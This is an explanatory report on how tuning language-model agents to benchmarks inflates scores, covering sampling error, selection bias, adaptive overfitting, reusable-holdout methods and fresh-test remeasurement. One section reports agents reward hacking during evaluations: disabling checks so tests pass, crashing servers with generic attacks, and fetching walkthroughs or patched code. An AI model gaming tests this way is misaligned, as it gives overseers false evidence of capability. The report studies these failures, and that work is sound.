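# Benchmark hacking: how tuning language-model agents on a test can raise scores without raising capability

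## Agents, benchmarks and what a score estimates

Benchmark hacking means raising an AI system's score on a benchmark in ways that do not improve the ability the benchmark was designed to measure. A benchmark is a fixed sample of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Developers use benchmark scores to compare their systems, and buyers and government evaluators use them to judge what a system can do in practice. For decades, benchmarks mostly tested systems that sorted images or answered questions. Many newer ones give a language model a working computer and a job to finish on it, which makes the test more realistic but also gives the model more unintended ways to pass.

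### From prompt to pass or fail

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness (sometimes called a "scaffold"), which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. An agent is a model together with its harness, working over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The same model can get a different score in a different harness.

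The guide illustrates the parts with a coding task in which an agent must fix a security hole that lets users into a program when they leave the password field empty. Suppose the task came in the format of Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line jobs. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each Terminal-Bench task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated environment with the necessary files and software), a set of tests, and a reference solution showing that the job is possible.

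The harness sends the instruction to the model. The model replies with a command, perhaps one that lists the files of the login code. The harness runs the command in the container and sends back the output. The model then opens a file, changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Terminus 2, the harness that comes with Terminal-Bench, works this way. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes it as a loop that types keystrokes into a terminal session that stays open throughout.

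When the agent stops, a grader decides whether its attempt passes. The grader can be code, tests or a judging model. In the login example, one test submits an empty password and another omits the password. If the program rejects both logins, the task counts as solved, and nobody has to look at the repair.

The usual score is the share of tasks solved. Because a model's output varies, an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets. The measure pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt would score 50% on pass@1 and about 88% on pass@3, with no change in capability.

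### The score as an estimate

Most people care more about how an agent would do on new tasks of the same kind than about whether it can repair one particular login program. A published score is an estimate, based on a sample of tasks, of the agent's expected score on those new tasks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by supposing that the tasks in a benchmark came at random from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of tasks. The score then has a sampling error, as an opinion poll does. Where each task counts as either passed or failed, the standard error is

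SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of tasks passed and n the number of tasks. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks. For an agent that passes 70% of them, the formula gives √(0.7 × 0.3 / 89) = 0.049, or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 60% to about 80%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Getting it down to one point at this pass rate would take 2,100.

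*Task-CoEvolve* (2026), a paper on automatic harness tuning, reports scores in this range. Its search proposed ten altered harnesses for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ran each on all 89 tasks. The original harness scored 70.8%. The best of the ten matched it, and the other nine scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. The gap between 64.0% and 70.8% is only six tasks. If the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points.

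Both harnesses faced the same tasks, however, and in such cases Miller recommends comparing results task by task. When two systems tend to fail the same tasks, much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error falls to about 5 points. Chance could still easily produce a gap of 6.8. Published rankings often depend on gaps like this. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

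Running every task several times averages out the variation between attempts, but it doesn't remove the error that comes from using these 89 tasks rather than a different 89. In an example of Miller's where task difficulty is spread evenly, unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of the variance. Groups of related tasks add to the uncertainty because they provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated tasks. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error.

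The super-population is an assumption. People wrote the Terminal-Bench tasks by hand, and what counts as another task "of the same kind" is partly a matter of judgement. A more serious limitation for benchmark hacking is that the formula accounts only for chance in which tasks were drawn. If a developer has spent months adjusting an agent to these 89 tasks, the formula will still give 4.9 points, even though the score may be systematically too high.

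### Why some tasks have to stay unseen

The standard defence in machine learning is to divide the tasks by use. Developers can use a training set however they like. They use a validation set repeatedly to compare candidates during development. They use a held-out set only for the final measurement, not to develop or choose the system. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 in this way. An automatic procedure rewrote the harness using 45 training tasks, results on 10 validation tasks determined which version to keep, and the final score came from 34 held-out tasks.

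The division makes the score less precise. With 34 tasks and a pass rate of 70%, the standard error rises from 4.9 points to 7.9. A developer with a small benchmark therefore has to choose between a more precise score that tuning may have inflated and one that is less affected by tuning but too noisy to detect a modest gain.

Whether a set of tasks is held out depends on how people have used its scores. Suppose a developer writes twenty versions of a prompt, runs each on the 34 reserved tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score reflects both ability and luck, so the highest will tend to overstate that version's ability, even though the model never trained on the tasks and even if the developer never read them. This is selection bias, and its size depends on the number of candidates and the noise in each score. If the developer then uses that result to write twenty more versions,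 the choices begin to fit chance features of the sample, which is adaptive overfitting. Using the 34 tasks to choose between prompts makes them a validation set.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) reports experiments in which language models tried to improve an agent's harness, guided by validation scores. As one would expect, the final candidate's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search in 115 of 162 runs. The paper notes that the test tasks may have differed from the validation tasks, so it claims only that the best visible score is optimistic.

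*AI Agents That Matter* argues that without proper held-out tasks, developers can take shortcuts unintentionally. Automatic search makes this easier. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) notes that a search with a large enough budget and a fixed set of tasks can find changes that raise the score but leave performance on other tasks unchanged or worse.

Researchers have never followed the rule very closely. Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that statistical theory called for locking test sets in a vault, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use. He says of benchmarks that "they shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." How far that success extends to agents is an open question, and much of the evidence on benchmark hacking bears on it.

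### Three ways a score can mislead

With adaptive overfitting, the agent really does solve the tasks it passes, such as repairing the login program. But its score is a misleading guide to its performance on other tasks, because a person or search procedure fitted the agent to the peculiarities of this sample. For example, its prompt might include a reminder to check for missing passwords because two benchmark tasks happened to depend on that check.

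In reward hacking, an agent satisfies the grader without doing the intended task, so its passes are false. An agent that can edit files might alter the password tests so that they always succeed. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman searched for such cases in the evaluation records of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) where they work. They found agents that disabled checks in the code so that the tests would pass. On an internal benchmark where agents must exploit a specific software flaw, some agents crashed the target server with generic attacks instead. At least 4.8% of the records on that benchmark contained a success obtained this way.

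NIST says, in a background page to the same work, that a measurement's validity depends on whether the agent violated the evaluator's intent, not on the model's state of mind. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) concludes that, for design purposes, every action available to the agent that can improve the score is in effect part of the task. Held-out tasks are a poor defence, because an agent that can fool the grader on old tasks can usually fool the same grader on new ones.

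A score can also be wrong because of faults in the instrument, meaning everything that turns an agent's behaviour into a published number: tasks, grader, logging and aggregation. These faults can raise or lower a score. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. The grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random elements that made an exact match impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because the harness also changed, the faults do not account for the whole 53-point rise, but the original score was plainly a poor measure of the model's capability. Smaller repairs are routine. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of the 89 tasks after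 community review, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

Contamination, a related cause, occurs when test tasks or their answers are in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. Contamination of training data works much like overfitting, since the model does better on these tasks than it would on new ones. Models now learn from huge collections of web text, and Hardt observes that evaluators cannot know what a given model has seen. Contamination during a test looks more like reward hacking. Hamin and Edelman found agents searching the internet for walkthroughs of security challenges and downloading newer versions of a program that already had the bug fixed. Such cases made up at least 0.3% of the records on one benchmark and 0.1% on another.

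Authors do not always distinguish reward hacking from overfitting in the same way. *SpecBench* (2026) counts an optimisation as "reward hacking" whenever it improves a public score without improving a private one. For some of its tasks, that means fitting the public test cases too closely, which this report calls overfitting. Rates of "reward hacking" in different papers may therefore measure quite different things.

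### Two uses of "benchmark hacking"

*On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) uses "benchmark hacking" to mean developers tuning a model to score highly without improving "true generalization" or faithfully solving the intended problem. It studies machine learning contests, where entrants can invent a better method or make many small adjustments that suit only the task at hand. Developers also have an incentive to tune for the score outside contests. *Leaderboard Incentives* points out that when people use rankings to compare language models, developers have reason to prepare for the ranking specifically.

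Others use the phrase for what agents do. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, apply it to shortcuts they found an agent taking during training at the AI company Poolside. The company's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) calls four coding benchmarks "vulnerable to benchmark hacking" because agents could find reference solutions in leftover version history or on the web. The later version of the contest paper, Qiu, Yu and Xu's *Performance Manipulation* (2026), now treats "benchmark hacking" as another name for reward hacking by AI agents, and describes the contestants' behaviour as its human counterpart.

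This report covers both uses because a reader who sees only a score cannot tell whether a developer's tuning or an agent's shortcut raised it. The two can also occur together. A developer who keeps whichever version of an agent scores highest may be selecting for skill at fooling the grader.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how far scores can be trusted, and they answer different questions.

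- Mathematical theory gives limits on how far a reused test set can mislead, under stated assumptions. It does not settle how far real ones have.
- Remeasurement takes existing systems and runs them on a fresh test set, meaning new tasks collected after the fact. It can show whether old gains carried over, though a drop may also mean that the new tasks are harder.
- Controlled experiments tune an agent on one set of tasks and test it on another. They come closest to isolating the effect of tuning, for the models and search budgets that the experimenters tried.
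- Surveys of papers and leaderboards show how often developers keep tasks back and report their uncertainty. They cannot show that any particular score is inflated.
- Audits look for passes that an agent earned, or could earn, without doing the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found at least one major flaw in each of ten widely used benchmarks. A flaw that an agent could exploit is not yet evidence that agents have exploited it.
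- Case reports follow a single benchmark after someone finds a fault in its grader. Where records of the agents' actions survive, re-grading them with corrected code can show how much of an old score was due to the fault.

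## Theory: how much a reused test set can mislead

Statistical theory bounds both errors that come from reusing a test set, selection bias and adaptive overfitting, but the bounds on adaptive overfitting are much weaker.

### Luck in picking the best

Suppose a developer tests fifty prompts for an agent on a benchmark of 100 tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. The prompts are equally good, each with a true success rate of 60%, so each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. If the scores are independent and approximately normal, the highest of the fifty will be on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, at 60 + 2.25 × 4.9, or about 71%. The chosen prompt's expected score on new tasks is still 60%.

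This selection bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. It would be about 7.5 points for ten prompts and 16 for a thousand. It grows much faster as the number of tasks shrinks. The Terminal-Bench split described earlier left ten validation tasks for choosing between versions of a harness. If ten versions all had a true success rate of 70% and their errors were independent, the best score on ten tasks would average about 90%.

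But the errors are not independent, because all fifty prompts run the same model on the same 100 tasks. If the sample happens to contain many hard tasks, every score falls, which does not help any prompt beat the others. The bias comes only from luck that differs between prompts. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 11 points to 7.8, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces them to 3.5. The shared error remains, but it is as likely to lower the scores as to raise them.

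Real candidates also differ in ability. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, gives a formula for this case. When a search measures several candidates on fresh tasks, the one with the best measured gain overstates its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) σ κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates (2.25 for fifty), and h² is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between candidates. With fifty equally good prompts, h² is zero and the formula gives the same 11 points as before. If real differences and luck each have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, the winner looks about 15.6 points better than the average candidate but is really about 7.8 points better.

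The same paper considers a search that accepts any change with a positive measured gain. If a change really lowers the score by 2 points and is measured with noise of 2 points, the search accepts it about 16% of the time. When it is accepted, its measured gain averages about 1 point.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the bias on real leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked all the models again on that sample, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded the same model's score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the average excess to the full number of tasks. The method allows for correlated errors because it uses all the models' actual results on the same sampled tasks.

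On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks with 173 entries at the time, two entries shared the lead at 79.2%. The correction to that score was 0.9 points. If the 13 entries that Xu and colleagues placed in the leading tier had been equally good, and the errors in their scores had been independent, the expected overstatement would have been about 3 points. The smaller correction still matters on this leaderboard, because seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were less than 0.9 points.

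Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Their method uses only the entries on a leaderboard, so it cannot account for versions that a developer tried on the same tasks and discarded before submitting one.

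### Candidates fixed in advance

The calculations so far concern averages, but a guarantee also has to cover bad luck. The standard guarantee takes two steps to derive. Blum and Hardt (2015) start from it in *The Ladder*, their paper on machine learning competitions.

Start with one candidate, chosen without looking at the test tasks. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, can stray from its expected value:

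P( |score − true rate| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Now take k candidates, all fixed in advance. The chance that at least one of the scores is off by more than ε cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is the union bound. The right-hand side becomes 2k exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores, including the highest, are within ε of their true values. The union bound holds no matter how the candidates' errors are correlated.

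With 100 tasks and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 19.5 points for 50 prompts and 24.7 for 5,000. The hundredfold increase in prompts adds only about five points because k appears inside a logarithm. The error grows as √(log(k)/n), and Blum and Hardt prove that no method of computing a leaderboard can improve on that rate in the worst case.

*Quantitative Overfitting Management* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) rearranges the same formula to show developers how large a test set they need. To keep the error within 5 points with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 740 tasks to test one system, and only about twice as many (1,520) to test fifty systems fixed in advance.

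### When scores guide the next candidate

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a candidate that does not depend on the test sample. This condition fails once a developer sees the first score before writing the second prompt. By the fiftieth prompt, 49 earlier results have influenced the wording. As Hubis and colleagues point out, the union bound over fifty candidates then no longer gives its guarantee. One remedy is to use a new test set for every candidate, but at the error level above, fifty rounds would take about 76,000 tasks.

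A weaker guarantee still holds. Hardt and Recht (2021) derive it in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* using a tree of possible candidates. Suppose the developer uses a fixed rule to choose each new candidate from the scores so far. The first candidate is at the root of the tree. Its score on n tasks can take n + 1 values, from no passes to n passes, and each value leads to a possible second candidate. Each of those also has n + 1 possible scores, and the branching continues in the same way, so after k scores the rule could have led to any of (n + 1)ᵏ candidates.

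The developer follows only one path through this tree. But the whole tree depends only on the rule, so it is fixed before anyone draws the test tasks, and the union bound applies to every candidate in it. Replacing k by (n + 1)ᵏ in the earlier formula turns log(k) into k log(n + 1). The possible error now grows as √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. For fifty rounds on an 89-task benchmark, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

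At least for yes-or-no questions, a simple attack produces an error of the same order as this upper bound, so the bound isn't weak merely because the proof is crude.

### A majority vote of random guesses

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items with secret answers. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject can submit answer sheets and learn each sheet's overall score.

1. The attacker fills in 100 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every item. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.
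2. Whenever a sheet scores below half, the attacker reverses all its answers, so 49% becomes 51%. After this step the sheets score 51.26% on average.
3. For each item, the attacker takes a majority vote of the 100 sheets and submits the result as a final sheet.

On a typical item, about 51.26 of the 100 votes are now correct, with a standard deviation of 5. More than 50 votes are therefore correct about 60% of the time, so the final sheet, which takes the majority vote, scores about 60% on these 1,000 items. On new items the votes are coin tosses, and the same procedure has an accuracy of 50%.

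Submitting the best of the 100 sheets would have given about 54%. The vote does better because it uses a little information from every score, while selection uses only the highest. The vote's gain is close to √(k/n)/π, so with 400 sheets the attacker would reach about 69%.

Blum and Hardt's version of the attack discards the below-average sheets instead of reversing them, and reaches the same rate of growth. Attacks of this type involve very little adaptivity. As Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) note in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, all the queries are independent of one another, and only the final combination uses the feedback.

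It is normal practice to combine many weak signals that each looked good on a test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who does this in good faith. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation also showed up in the holdout data, and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random.

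### The reusable holdout

As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues proposed putting a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can do anything with the training set, but can query the holdout set only through Thresholdout. The program handles each candidate as follows.

1. It computes the candidate's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
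3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the candidate has not noticeably overfitted.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed "overfitting budget".
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual. It guarantees that replacing one example in the holdout set would barely change the probability of any answer. An analyst therefore cannot detect the effect of single examples or tune a candidate to them. Most answers also reveal almost nothing about the holdout set, so the number of queries can grow exponentially with its size, provided that few candidates overfit.

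In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst's classifier from overfitting to the holdout set. In a second simulation, where 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The formal guarantee requires about 1.3 million examples even for modest demands (fifty queries, an error of at most 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one). Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in the proof for direct use, and their simulation worked with much less noise than the proof requires. Still, the method suits large collections of inexpensive examples. With 89 tasks, enough noise to hide the effect of any one of them would also hide most real improvements.

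### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt observed that a competition needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen queries. Their algorithm, the Ladder, avoids this limit by leaving most queries unanswered.

1. The organiser fixes a step size, for example 1 point.
2. A participant submits a candidate, and the organiser scores it on the hidden test set.
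3. If it beats the best previous score by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score, and the participant learns only that there was no clear improvement.

The proof uses the same tree as before, but with most of the branches removed. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and every update moves the best score by at least one step, so a step of 1 point allows at most about a hundred updates, however many candidates people submit. A list of when the updates happened and what the new scores were describes everything participants have learned, so the union bound has far fewer possible histories to cover. With a suitable step, the error in the best score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which again depends on k only through its logarithm, even though the candidates are adaptive.

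Blum and Hardt also give a version that computes the step from the data. It compares two candidates item by item and registers an improvement only if the average difference exceeds its estimated standard error. Suppose two harnesses get different results on 17 of 89 tasks. The leaderboard does not change if the new harness wins ten of those and loses seven, but it shows the new score if the harness wins eleven and loses six. This is a lenient test, roughly equivalent to a significance level of 0.15, and Blum and Hardt describe it as a heuristic.

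They then ran the majority-vote attack against both kinds of leaderboard, with 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard became less accurate with every batch of submissions. The Ladder's error was no larger than chance alone would produce among that many random sheets, because each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck. On 1,785 real submissions to a contest run by the competition platform Kaggle, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

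Its protection depends on having a single ranking. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that report several criteria, such as accuracy on different kinds of task, and let users weight them as they like. A submission that sets no overall record may still be the best under some weighting, which means many more submissions receive an informative answer. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows only with log(k). If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log(k), the required size grows with √k, the same as for answering every adaptive query.

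Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks. Their attacker submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record. In the other, it saw the task-by-task results of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. Seeing task-by-task results raised the gap between reused and held-out scores from 4.1 to 8.4 points, averaged over the benchmarks (each figure is a 90th percentile across trials). It also raised the share of trials in which the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones, from 49% to 95%. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness affects ordinary development. Agent developers usually see much more than an overall score, including which tasks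 failed and a full record of what the agent did.

### How much information a few bits can carry

The proofs for the tree and the Ladder both count the different candidates that the feedback could have produced. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the principle in general form, building on the work of Dwork and colleagues. Suppose a final candidate depends on the test set only through a message, and the message comes from a list M that someone fixed before seeing the test set. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that a message could produce has a score within

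√( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value, where |M| is the number of possible messages. A message of b bits allows at most 2ᵇ possibilities. It does not matter how long the search was or how cleverly anyone conducted it, as long as everything it learned from the test set fits into the message.

This leads to a stricter Ladder, in which the developer hears a single bit after each submission, "improved" or "not improved". Suppose the developer has fixed a limit of T submissions and K improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. To describe what the developer knew at the j-th improvement, one only has to say at which of the other T − 1 submissions the remaining j − 1 improvements occurred. The number of possibilities is the binomial coefficient

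N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

Dividing the failure probability equally among the K possible improvements gives an error bound for the j-th one:

ε_j = √( ln(2 N_j K / δ) / (2n) )

Bertran and colleagues use 50 submissions, 7 improvements, 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05. At the first improvement, the number of possible histories, N, is 1 and the bound is 2.4 points. At the seventh, N is about 14 million, but the bound has only roughly doubled, to 4.7 points.

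Agent benchmarks rarely have 5,000 tasks. Terminal-Bench has 89, which, with everything else unchanged, gives a bound of about 18 points at the first improvement and 35 at the seventh. The table compares this with other ways of using 89 tasks, all calculated from the formulas above at 95% confidence.

| What the developer learned from the test | Error bound, 5,000 examples | Error bound, 89 tasks |
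|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one system, fixed in advance | 1.9 points | 14 points |
| Nothing: 50 systems, all fixed in advance | 2.8 points | 21 points |
| One bit per submission, at the first improvement | 2.4 points | 18 points |
| One bit per submission, at the seventh improvement | 4.7 points | 35 points |
| 50 exact overall scores | 21 points | No guarantee |

The bound is wide largely because the benchmark is small. With 89 tasks, it is 14 points even for a single system that nobody tuned. Bertran and colleagues give a sharper version for pass-or-fail results, which is roughly half as wide when accuracy is near 94% but helps much less at mid-range accuracy. For an agent that scores 70% on 89 tasks at its seventh improvement, the sharper version allows a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. Getting the simpler bound down to 5 points would take about 4,400 tasks.

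The 35-point figure is a bound for the worst possible search, and a typical search may inflate scores on small agent benchmarks by far less. But after seven rounds of improvement on 89 tasks, this kind of theory can't show that a 10-point gain is real, even if the developer limited feedback to one bit per run. Evidence that the gain is real has to come from tasks that the search did not use.

In practice, developers get much more than one bit of feedback. A list of passes and failures on 89 tasks carries up to 89 bits. After a single run that returns such a list, the same formula allows an error of 61 points for whatever the developer builds next. The one-bit bound also requires the developer to set the limits on submissions and improvements before starting. It does not hold if the test tasks were in the model's training data, because the candidate then contains information about them that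 did not come from the feedback.

Some designers of self-improving agents are trying to build this discipline into the search. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents REUSE, a method in which the agent learns only whether each proposed change passed. The method divides a fixed error allowance among all possible histories of pass-or-fail decisions, so every test remains valid for a finite sample even though the test set is reused.

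### Why practice may be kinder than the worst case

Researchers found little adaptive overfitting when they collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and when they reviewed over a hundred Kaggle competitions. If the worst case were typical, popular benchmarks would have lost their value within a few hundred submissions. Theorists have since looked for features of ordinary research that make overfitting so much milder than in the worst case.

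One is that competing models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have matched on 62%. When two models nearly always succeed and fail together, one cannot be very lucky on a sample while the other is very unlucky, so testing both makes the test set only slightly less reliable than testing one.

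Mania and colleagues used the similarity between models to derive tighter bounds. For models fixed in advance, the standard calculation guaranteed accuracy estimates to within 1 percentage point for up to about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Their bound allowed about four times as many. The possible benefit is larger in the adaptive case. If a small enough set of models can represent all those in the tree, the error can grow as √(√k/n) instead of √(k/n).

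Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on a Hugging Face leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between more accurate models and between related ones. Two harnesses around the same model have even more in common, which should limit selection bias when a developer compares them. But random variation between attempts can increase that bias, because even identical agents differ from run to run and a search can select one that was lucky.

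The possible gain from overfitting also depends on how many answers each question allows. The majority-vote attack works because a random guess between two answers is right half the time, and because flipping every answer on a sheet that scores below half gives one that scores above half. With a thousand possible labels, a random guess is almost always wrong, and learning that it is wrong reveals little about the right answer. Feldman and colleagues prove that for m equally likely answers the possible gain is at most about √(k/(nm)), as long as k is small compared with n/m. An attacker then needs at least about m times as many queries to overfit by the same amount.

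Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, using an existing model's predictions to narrow down the likely labels. Their best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries on 50,000 images. In the yes-or-no example, the same ratio of queries to items gained 10 points. They add that a well-meaning practitioner is unlikely to carry out such an elaborate attack by accident.

Most agent tasks are even less like yes-or-no questions. A random edit to a broken login program will almost never fix it, so an agent's developer cannot start with guesses that are right half the time. This rules out the textbook attack, but a developer can still read the failed attempts and write task-specific hints into the prompt.

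Bertran and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that successful strategies are short. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores and end up with a recipe that a colleague could follow from one line naming a type of model, a training method and a few settings. If so, the recipe can contain little information about the test set. They tested the idea with AI research agents and found that a prompt of 32 tokens (word fragments) was usually enough for a fresh agent to reproduce a strategy. The formal guarantee is still loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a message of up to 32 tokens gives an error bound of about 20 points with 5,000 examples and no guarantee with 89. The bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although sensible recipes are a tiny fraction of them.

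The argument applies quite well to agents because their harnesses vary in length. If a harness gains from one general instruction, such as "run the tests before finishing", that instruction can hold little information about the peculiarities of 89 tasks. Thousands of lines of rules and special cases, added over months, can hold much more.

Researchers' habits may help too. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. Hardt and Recht say the pressure to publish record results encourages this habit, though they do not think the habit and model similarity explain everything. An automatic search that reads every failed run and keeps any version with a higher score does not work this way unless someone designs it to.

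## Remeasurement: old results checked on fresh tests

To measure how much harm reusing a test has done in practice, researchers need to run the old systems on new tasks. Some rebuild the test with its original method, years after the first version came out. Others use a benchmark whose makers kept some of the tasks private from the start.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divided the difference between a system's old and new scores into three parts:

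old score − new score = A + D + E

A is the old score minus the system's true success rate on tasks like the old ones. It includes adaptive overfitting and, for language models, contamination. D is the true success rate on tasks like the old ones minus the rate on tasks like the new ones, so it is positive when the new tasks are harder. E is the sampling error of the new test. Experimenters see only the sum of the three. They can make E small by collecting many tasks. With 10,000 tasks, it is about one percentage point either way. But they need further evidence to tell A from D.

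### New images for old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues rebuilt two image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after almost a decade of heavy use. They drew new CIFAR-10 candidates from the larger image collection the original test came from. For ImageNet, they again used photos from Flickr, taken from about the same years as the originals. They copied the original labelling instructions. Two graduate students labelled the CIFAR-10 candidates, a job originally done by paid students, and crowd workers judged the ImageNet candidates. The new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet test had 10,000.

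Every model did worse on the fresh tests. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. When an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five guesses, the best model's accuracy fell by 6 points, about as much as the field had gained in five years.

The rankings barely moved, however. The top ImageNet model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, with both at 72.2% on the new images. AlexNet, one of the oldest neural networks in the comparison, was 64th on both tests. Straight lines fitted the results well:

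- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A gain of one point on the old ImageNet test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. If the progress had come from years of tuning to the old test, later models would have kept improving on the old images while stalling on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues then checked whether the new tests were harder than the old ones. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, varying only how many crowd workers had to agree that a picture showed its category. With average agreement of 73%, accuracy fell by 11.8 points. With 85% it fell by 3.2, and with 93% it rose by 2.1. A detail of the selection procedure could move scores by 14 points, more than the drop they were trying to explain. The extra difficulty seems to have affected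 machines more than people. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old, even among the images that models found hardest.

### Why a preserved ranking points to harder tasks

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how harder tasks could lower every score yet keep the order. Suppose a system has skill s, task difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the system solves a task of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its expected score is then

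Φ( (s − μ) / √(1 + σ²) )

A harder test has a higher μ, and if the spread of difficulties stays the same, the quantity inside Φ falls by the same amount for every system. If it falls by 0.5, a score of 95% becomes 87%, 80% becomes 63% and 60% becomes 40%. The strongest system loses the fewest points, and the ranking stays the same.

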